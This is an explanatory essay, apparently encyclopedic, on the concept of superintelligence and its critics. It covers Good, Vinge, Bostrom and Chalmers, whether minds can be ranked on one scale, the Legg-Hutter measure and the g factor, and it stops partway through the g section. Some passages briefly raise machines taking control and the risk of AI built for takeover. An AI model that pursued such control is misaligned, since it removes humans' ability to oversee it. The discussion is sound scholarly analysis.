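# Superintelligence as humanity's successor: the concept and its critics

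## What does "superintelligence" mean, and what does the word assume?

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the human level. The word usually refers to a future AI system that would outdo people at almost every kind of thinking. Its standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes as describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest". Many writers on AI risk take this concept for granted and ask when such a system might arrive and whether anyone could control it. Critics doubt that minds can be ranked from lesser to greater in the way the prefix "super" suggests, and some doubt that the concept refers to a single kind of thing.

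### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

Worry about superintelligence predates the word. Alan Turing supposed in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Turing, developed the idea into an argument. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

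Three years later, Good (1965) named this machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do that better than people too, and its designs would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

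Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that passage at a NASA symposium and thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) mostly wrote of "superhuman intelligence" and listed several routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would differ in kind. He admitted that it was hard to say how it would differ, but asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would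 ever add up to a human insight.

Bostrom's early definition also stayed close to Good's. The 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. Bostrom's *FAQ*, posted the same year, adds that the definition leaves open what the intellect runs on (a computer, a network, a human brain with extra circuitry) and whether it is conscious.

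The 2014 book contains a second version as well. Some thirty pages after the definition at the head of this section comes a passage, which Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes, where superintelligences outperform "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". "Many" asks for less than "virtually all", so a system with one large blind spot might pass this test and fail the other. The comparison group changes too, from humans in general to the best of them. Elsewhere in the book "strong superintelligence" means something vastly above the combined intellect of contemporary humanity. Bostrom offered the definition as tentative, and the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) notes that he concedes its vagueness. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes a small repair for tasks that have a ceiling. No machine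 can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, so there it need only play optimally. (The US government's use of "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026, is a separate matter.)

Bostrom also asked in what way a mind might be super, and gave three answers. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary that the researcher Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group, sets them out:

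- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. One that ran ten thousand times as fast as a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, according to a passage in organism.earth's collection of Bostrom quotations.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and does best on work that splits into parallel parts.
- A quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans manage tasks that are beyond other animals.

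Each form has a different "direct reach", meaning the tasks it handles well itself. Bostrom held that all the forms have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others.

Grace's notes consider what a tenfold increase would mean for each form. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. It is not obvious what a tenfold increase in the quality of a mind would mean, since a mind can get better in several ways. Nobody has a unit for this form, although it sounds most like what people mean by a "higher" intelligence and Vinge also thought it the important one.

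### From narrow AI to an intelligence explosion

Writers on AI usually place superintelligence at the end of a sequence, after narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world's best chess player, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that no chess program could find its way to city hall. Narrow systems rank below humans in this sequence, even when they beat every human at their task, because they do so few things. AGI is AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks humans can do, at about their level.

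AGI, the middle term, is the most loosely defined of the three. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects about twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that could replace human brains in work ranging from running a factory to planning a battle. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In a 2023 book, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. Under that definition, superintelligence would differ from AGI mainly in how far it exceeds human ability.

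Good's argument is supposed to carry AI from the middle of the sequence to the end. The philosopher David Chalmers restated it in three steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He describes an explosion in which every generation of machines builds a cleverer one. "AI" matches an average person, "AI+" outdoes the cleverest person alive, and "AI++" is as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will come, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something gets in the way. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and wrote about it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers would not define any of the three terms. The published paper does define them, but its definition of AI++ still depends on the reader having some idea of how far, and in what ways, a person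 is above a mouse.

Bostrom put the mechanism as a ratio, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports in a review of the book:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human developers, but past a "crossover point" most of it comes from the system itself. If the effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, constant recalcitrance makes intelligence grow exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if it rises faster than that, growth slows down. The pace after the crossover therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, which nobody had measured when Bostrom wrote.

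Brundage's review collects several doubts from 2014 and 2015. The economist Robin Hanson thought "intelligence" just meant having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get quickly ahead of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that machines and humans might both hit a wall of complexity, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

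In Bostrom's account, the path to superintelligence need not pass through AGI. The explosion, in the definition that Agar quotes, may start from a system that is "perhaps sub-human in most respects" but has a special talent for programming and AI research. The argument then needs a further step, from machines that are ever better at designing machines to machines that are better than people at virtually everything. Good's version did not need that step because it began with a machine that already surpassed people in every area.

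### What critics find in the word

Critics find three assumptions in talk of superintelligence. The most basic is that there is a single scale of general excellence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model: all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that even the curve of an intelligence explosion requires it. Someone who draws time along the bottom and intelligence up the side has already supposed that intelligence is the sort of thing that fits on an axis. Bostrom's account of the future reads that way, with a machine below the "human baseline", then level with it, then level with all of humanity combined. His definition is more modest than his narrative, though. A machine could beat people in one domain after another without anyone adding the results into a total. (Whether the total makes sense is the subject of the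 next section.)

The word also assumes a line of development that runs from animals through humans to machines. Good's lizard, baby and Newton are points on this line. Vinge expected the coming change to put the future as far from the human past as humans are from "the lower animals". Bostrom gives humans an unflattering place on the line, describing them as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", who filled the position because they got there first. Biologists have their own objections to treating evolution as a line.

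People say "a superintelligence" as they would say "a person", and picture one mind with one set of aims. Good expected separate machines to link up until it became "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several", and imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he predicts that man will probably build his *deus ex machina* "in his own image". Bostrom asked whether the internet could become a kind of virtual skull for a "unified super-intellect". But his definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single mind, and the idea of collective superintelligence seems to suggest otherwise. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, considers minds that divide and merge at will, which would leave no stable number of individuals.

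A person can accept any of these assumptions and reject the others. Someone can believe in a scale of intelligence, for example, without believing that evolution moves species up it. Hanson allows that machines could become better than people at a great many tasks, but denies that there is one thing inside them that improves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the scale, but hold that an AI which makes silly mistakes may still have outstanding general intelligence. Refuting one assumption therefore leaves much of the idea intact, and critics do not always say which assumption they are disputing.

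Two similar-sounding charges recur in these arguments, anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as motives or a unified self, to something that may lack them. In a talk summarised in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave the example that people who are told a program "reads" find it natural to assume that it does something close to what a human reader does. Anthropocentrism means using human abilities or interests as the standard for judging other minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes are not the standard for AGI if they have general intelligence too. Being bad at spelling counts against an ape only because humans care about spelling.

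Both sides make the second charge, anthropocentrism. Bostrom says the gap between a dumb and a clever person looks large only "from an anthropocentric perspective", meaning that people underestimate how far intelligence could exceed their own. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think measuring intelligence beyond the human level in human terms is itself anthropocentric.

The machines in question are already capable. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians posed in 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem, according to a December 2026 article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that a system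 it tested on very hard simulated medical cases was 83% accurate, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. AI has also done well outside technical subjects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

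## Can minds be ranked on a single scale?

Predictions that machines will overtake people usually assume that there is a "human level" of intelligence to surpass. Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin their case against the linear model by challenging this assumption, calling the human level shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled".

People have moved the mark for high intelligence when machines reached it. They once counted mastery of chess as a summit of human intellect, but stopped once computers had mastered it. This alone proves little, because people may have learned from chess programs that chess takes less general intelligence than they had supposed, which would be a good reason to move the mark.

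The vagueness is harder to explain away. To calculate how much general intelligence a system has, a researcher must divide all of thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, test the system on every type and combine the results. The researcher may also lower the total for gross incompetence at an important task, so that a chess program's skill at chess cannot make up for its failures elsewhere. The result might be a score of 3.56. Another researcher, using a different list of tasks and different weights, can build a model that is about as plausible and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that such a rival model will always exist and that any precise score is therefore arbitrary.

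Critics who call the mark unprincipled are objecting to its anthropocentrism. Every thinker finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. Humans learn to speak easily but struggle with abstract logic, hold very little in working memory and soon lose skills and facts. They also depend on a narrow range of environments, since almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Calling a language model stupid because it can't function in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as calling people stupid because they do worse in water than dolphins.

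If performance in every domain had a real common cause, researchers would know how to weight the tasks and could rank minds on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a cause exists. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complicated processing, but they see no clear reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles, and leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human brains do. (The next section covers how far test scores rise and fall together.) They prefer to define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence in this sense becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, and it varies along a huge number of dimensions.

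This argument doesn't rule out every comparison. Health has no natural unit either, and any health score would depend on debatable weights, but people can tell without a score that an athlete is healthier than a patient in intensive care.

### A worked example

Invented scores for three systems show which comparisons survive the objection.

| System | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
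|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 66.7 | 52 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 67 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 81 |

A narrowly beats B if all the domains are weighted equally, but B wins comfortably if the third domain counts for more. Neither set of weights is wrong, so we can't say whether A or B is more intelligent until someone decides which domains matter more.

C beats A and B in every domain, so it comes first under any positive weights. One system dominates another when it does at least as well in every domain on a list and better in at least one, which can be checked without calculating a total score. The weights affect only the size of C's lead. Switching from equal weights to the other set cuts its lead over B from 20 points to 14 and increases its lead over A from about 18 points to 29.

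Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires something close to dominance, which doesn't need a total either, so showing that totals are arbitrary does not refute it. The objection is much stronger against curves of rising intelligence and phrases such as "1000x smarter", which need both a total and a unit. Even on a single test, any ratio depends on convention. In the first domain, where C scores 95 and B scores 60, C is about 1.6 times as good if we count right answers and eight times as good if we count mistakes (5 against 40).

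Chalmers concedes a version of this point about the intelligence explosion. He writes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails. For example, a quantity that doubles every year grows faster and faster on an ordinary scale, but rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers answers that only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence should count. But people formed those intuitions by dealing with other people, so they may not be reliable for comparing very different minds.

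With a fourth domain, in which A scores 50, B scores 60 and C scores only 20, C no longer dominates A or B. C still has the best average if all domains have equal weight (68.75, against 63.75 for B and 62.5 for A). But if the new domain has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, C comes last with 59, behind A with 60 and B with 63. Adding the domain also moves B ahead of A under equal weights, although neither has changed.

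If B were a typical human, whether C counted as superintelligent would depend heavily on how finely the domains were divided. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows some exceptions, but one domain in four is probably too many. If each of the first three domains were split into ten parts, C would fail at only one domain in 31, but if the fourth were split instead, it would fail at ten in 13. Applying "virtually all" therefore raises the problem of weights again. "Greatly exceeds" is also hard to apply, since C beats B by only five points in the third domain.

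Even so, a machine could surpass people even if minds can be measured in many ways. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a paper dated April 1, parodies the opposite view by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Largeness might mean height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth times height squared, it argues, so any machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. The parody works because a cargo ship is larger than a person by every ordinary measure. But it doesn't settle whether mental abilities increase together, as height and weight tend to, because getting better at one kind of thinking might make a mind worse at another.

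### Strange intelligence and savant systems

System C, brilliant in three domains and hopeless in the fourth, resembles the AI that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. They use "strange intelligence" to mean superhuman ability in some areas and subhuman performance in others. Sometimes both occur within one area, so that a striking insight comes with a mistake few humans would make. The opposite is "familiar intelligence", which resembles ours in what a system does or in how it does it. Familiarity comes in degrees. Dogs, for example, are more familiar than octopuses in most respects.

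These terms describe how a mind relates to the observer and do not rank minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that their vocabulary centres on humans, but they think being open about this is better than presenting human habits as an objective scale. They also ask who "we" are, because people differ too. A typical student will find a roommate's mind less strange than that of someone who can name the weekday of any date in the past century.

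The philosopher Susan Schneider had already described AI systems with this mixture of strengths and deficits. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls them "savant systems" and gives the chatbots of the time as examples. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of the internet to answer a question. They also made up answers, flattered their users, repeated biases from their training data and occasionally behaved erratically. Schneider considers them general intelligences all the same, because they combine material from different topics and senses. "Hyperintelligence" is her term for savant systems and superintelligences together. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of the savant, which has fed a stereotype about them.)

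Schneider mainly disputes the belief that AI must match humans before it can surpass them. By "strict AGI" she means a system that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on cognitive tasks. To produce one, developers would have to "dumb down" a chatbot's superhuman skills, which they have no reason to do. A savant system could therefore lose its deficits one by one and become superintelligent without ever having been humanlike. People who expect a humanlike machine to warn them that superintelligence is near may miss this transition.

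That argument is compatible with a single scale. If there were one, anything that rose from below human level to above it would at some point equal a human in overall intelligence, but its mix of abilities could be quite different. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to hikers who take different paths up a mountain and all pass the three-quarter mark. They go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

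They also predict that hyperintelligence is much more likely than a general superintelligence. As long as AI's architecture differs from that of people, they expect people to remain better at something. A different design is a good reason to expect different weak spots, but those weak spots may not fall below the human level. A machine whose worst skill was still better than ours would be superintelligent.

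### Does every mind need a weak spot?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he says people wrongly picture intelligence like loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius and then to a "super-loud" machine. He challenges them to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. No one has a measure that would do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but some of its other mental abilities are weak by human standards. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

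That conclusion is too strong. The parrot and the octopus may be like A and B, which nobody can rank without choosing weights, but a C could still exist. Kelly's argument from engineering matters more because it implies that C cannot exist. He argues that no designer can optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He points out that machines as a class have long outdone human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but that no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

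The engineering rule is plausible, but it compares generalists with specialists. A system could be worse than some specialised program in every domain and still beat every human in all of them. Kelly's conclusion also requires that the trade-offs of generality keep a machine below human level in at least one domain. The example of industrial machines supports this only to the extent that minds resemble bodies.

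The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to give a deeper reason in a 2017 essay, which he later updated for The Intrinsic Perspective. He contrasts two views of intelligence. On the "deistic" view, intelligence is a dial that runs from rocks, past mice and Einstein, to near-omniscience. On the evolutionary view, intelligence is adaptation to some part of an enormous space of possible problems, and different intelligences coexist like species on a riverbank. Hoel asks the reader to imagine a "superorganism" that is fitter than every other organism in that organism's own habitat. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, breed faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks such a creature can be defined but could not exist, and that the same is true of superintelligence.

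Hoel draws support from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that when an algorithm does better on one class of problems, it does worse on another. He does not rely on them directly, because they cover all possible problems, including ones no one is likely to encounter. He instead proposes a looser principle, that improving in one area usually means getting worse in another. He also mentions an experiment by Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a set of computer games.

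A reader's comment below the essay points out that the theorems have not stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a frontier where getting better at some problems means getting worse at others, but humans could be a long way from it, just as machines can go very fast even though the speed of light limits them. This reply seems right only if the frontier is far off, and neither Hoel nor the reader has a way to measure the distance. Hoel now accepts that individual systems can do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible. His original list of things that no single network could do began with "perfect Go", but a superintelligent machine would only have to play better than people, who do not play perfectly.

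Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had much the same argument in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said that human intelligence only seems general to humans. People are bad at chess, he argued, because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines (idealised general-purpose computers), he wrote, and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Generality in that sense does not help rank minds, because two systems that could both eventually learn anything computable may differ enormously in what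 they can do within a given time.

### Who chooses the domains of interest?

Under Bostrom's definition, a weakness matters only if it falls within the "domains of interest", and the definition leaves open whose interest counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that academics have been choosing these domains to reflect their own interests. They expect machines to do well at the kinds of tasks that graduate students and professors from rich Western countries have traditionally taken pride in. Grasping an object with five fingers and responding to someone's mood also take intelligence. If the domains leave out these skills, a machine could count as superintelligent and still be useless in a hospital ward.

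A replacement for AGI proposed by LeCun and three colleagues raises the same question. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), they call AGI a flawed concept because humans are not truly general. Their alternative is an AI that can learn to outdo people at "anything important that we can do" and can also supply skills that humans lack. Under this definition, C's low score in the fourth domain would not matter if C could learn to do better. But the definition depends on what counts as "important", just as the earlier one depended on what counts as "of interest", and it still compares AI with humans.

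Choosing a list of abilities can be reasonable. Someone worried about losing control of AI has good reason to look at strategy, persuasion and computer hacking, while an employer has good reason to look at other abilities. But the term "superintelligence" is unclear when people don't say which list they mean, because a system could dominate humans on one list and fail on another.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

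One way to avoid choosing is to include everything. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed a range of earlier definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A program fits this description, and so does a person pressing buttons.
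- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives. The rewards define the goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
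- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
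- Σ (sigma) is an instruction to add up the weighted rewards over all computable environments of this kind.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, a single number for the agent's intelligence.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all be given the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that it is best to assume the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on the Legg-Hutter measure.

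The measure gives some sensible results. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learning program that only records which actions have led to rewards scores higher. But K is uncomputable, meaning no program can work it out for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the score.

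Even within a single environment, which agent is better can depend on how much the future counts. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round, and another that averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 every time. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Their formula has no separate term for how much the future counts, because they let this depend on how each environment's limited reward is distributed over time.

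Hoel cites this measure as the mathematical form of the deistic view, and thinks that even Einstein would score low on it. He says humans are terrible at most possible problems, such as spotting the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. But the formula does not count problems equally. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the opposite complaint, that simple environments count for too much. Almost all environments have complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that do not. Hoel would need to show that people do badly in these simpler environments.

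The choice of reference machine causes a more serious problem. Swapping one machine for another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program describes. Legg and Hutter thought this number would be small for reasonable machines. But the formula uses the length as an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

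*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI has the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. But one can define an environment in which AIXI's first action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. If the measure uses a different reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with a different action can score close to 1.

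Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top score on some reference machine. For the agent that does nothing, this machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent stays still, but gives zero reward forever once it moves. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

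The machines in these proofs have been called unnatural, and a defender might hope that all natural machines give roughly the same ranking. The proofs don't rule that out, but nobody has found a good test for naturalness. In 2010 Markus Müller tried giving more weight to machines that others can easily simulate, but found that the calculation has no stable solution. Researchers could also require that a machine translate easily to and from some standard machine, but then they have to choose the standard. The reference machine still contains the arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

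Dominance does not help here, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents behave differently at some point, one environment leads them to that point, rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does, and another environment does the reverse. Even a genius therefore does not dominate a fool. Both this theorem and "no free lunch" lose their force once the perverse environments are excluded. Bostrom's definition therefore needs its restriction to domains of interest, even though that restriction looked like a weakness.

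### Can the argument do without a scale?

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence agree that there is no single scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn against building it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begin their answer to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* on the book's website with "No". They accept that progress may run into bottlenecks and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they argue that humans have left chimpanzees far behind even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that humans reached the moon despite the many limitations of their minds. They think a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

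The chimpanzee comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the critique of the linear model shows that AI is safe. It also shows that a mind can have a decisive advantage without being better at everything, if it is better at enough of the abilities that matter in a conflict of interests. Squirrels remember where they buried things better than people do, but people still control what happens to forests. The comparison is weaker as evidence that a similar gap will open between AI and humans. It shows that a gap exists below humans, but other arguments are needed to show that one is possible above them. The moon landing also took thousands of people and centuries of written knowledge, so it reflects what human societies can do, and a single human with no education would look much less impressive beside a chimpanzee.

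Chalmers makes a more exact attempt in a section of his paper called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more still. H is a capacity people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. If people can build a system with more G than their own, G will grow from one generation to the next and H will grow with it, unless something intervenes. If G grew by 10% per generation, it would pass a hundred times the human level after 49 generations.

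The link between G and H can be loose. It only has to hold for one type of system that people can build. H does not even have to rise in the systems that have G, as long as those systems get better at creating other systems that have H. Chalmers gives the example of happiness. There is little reason to think that good designers are happy, but they might be good at designing happy systems.

Chalmers's version avoids much of the critique because it does not require ranking whole minds, but a smaller scale problem remains. A 10% gain in programming ability is a ratio, so G needs a unit, and programming is itself a bundle of skills such as planning, writing code and finding faults. Chalmers also calls it an open question how far different capacities go together, and warns that correlations found in humans may not hold in machines. If they don't, a system's programming ability could grow explosively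 without making it good at science or politics.

An explosion in G and one H would also fall well short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which requires a great many Hs. But Chalmers's list of capacities that people care about includes making weapons and taking over the world, and a system that exploded in either of those would be dangerous even if it were bad at other things, such as writing poetry.

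### Better equipment or a new kind of thought?

Another objection is to the prefix "super". The advantages that people usually list for machines are speed, memory, tirelessness and the ability to copy what one system has learned into thousands of others. These are all better equipment for thinking, as a crane is better equipment for lifting. A future AI might therefore perform the same mental operations as people, with vastly greater resources, and never think a higher kind of thought. Anyone who expects more should be able to name an operation that such a system would have and people lack. It is also unclear why its conclusions should be called intelligent if no human, however patient, could ever follow them.

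The last question has an answer, because people can find a result without understanding it, as when a drug works before anyone knows why. Demanding a description of the missing operation is also unfair, since a dog could not describe what it lacks compared with a person. But that comparison assumes that people might stand to machines as dogs stand to people, which is the point in dispute.

Chalmers includes part of the objection in his argument by treating speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that merely runs faster does not become more intelligent. He adds that a small gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. Kelly has doubts about superhuman AI, but he expects people to invent ways of thinking that no animal has, just as they learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has.

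Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, so a machine that thinks as humans do but has much better equipment could qualify. The objection counts against two narrower ideas, Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" and Vinge's "strong superhumanity", which both describe a mind that could achieve something a faster human mind could not. Their defenders still need an example of a thought that no person could have reached with more time and memory.

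## Do abilities rise together in people, animals and AI systems?

Different abilities could still rise together in practice, even if logic doesn't require it. If the link were close enough, the choice of weights would hardly matter, because almost any weighting would rank minds in the same order. The psychologist Charles Spearman found some support for this in 1904. People who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, a pattern psychologists call the "positive manifold". Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained this pattern.

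### How a general factor comes out of a table of scores

Suppose that eight people take three tests, and that four of them pass each test.

| People | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Score on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | pass | pass | pass | 1.73 |
| One person | pass | fail | fail | −0.58 |
| One person | fail | pass | fail | −0.58 |
| One person | fail | fail | pass | −0.58 |
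| Two people | fail | fail | fail | −1.73 |

If a pass counts as +1 and a fail as −1, each test has an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, so the total variance across the three tests is 3. Any two tests agree for six people and disagree for two, so their correlation is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean the tests always agreed, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

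Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests whose scores vary most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The three tests are equally correlated, so they get equal weights of about 0.58. Someone who passes every test scores 3 × 0.58, or about 1.73. The variance of these scores is 2, or two-thirds of the total, so a researcher would report that the first component "explains 67% of the variance".

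"Explains" is too strong a word, because the 67% figure means only that one number per person captures two-thirds of the spread in this table. It doesn't mean that 67% of anybody's thinking relies on a general ability, and it doesn't identify a cause. The figure also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 would give 55%, and three unrelated tests would still give 33%. Factor analysis, a related method that sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, would attribute only 50% of the spread in this table to the common factor. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

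Whether a factor appears also depends on who takes the tests. If only the three people who passed everything had taken them, the scores would not vary and there would be no factor, although those three would be just as able. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* is a feature of a population and does not measure how general any one mind is.

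### What causes the correlations in people?

According to the review that opens *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. Independently assembled sets of tests yield *g* factors that correlate above 0.95, so the result does not depend on one particular set. *g* also predicts job performance, education and health.

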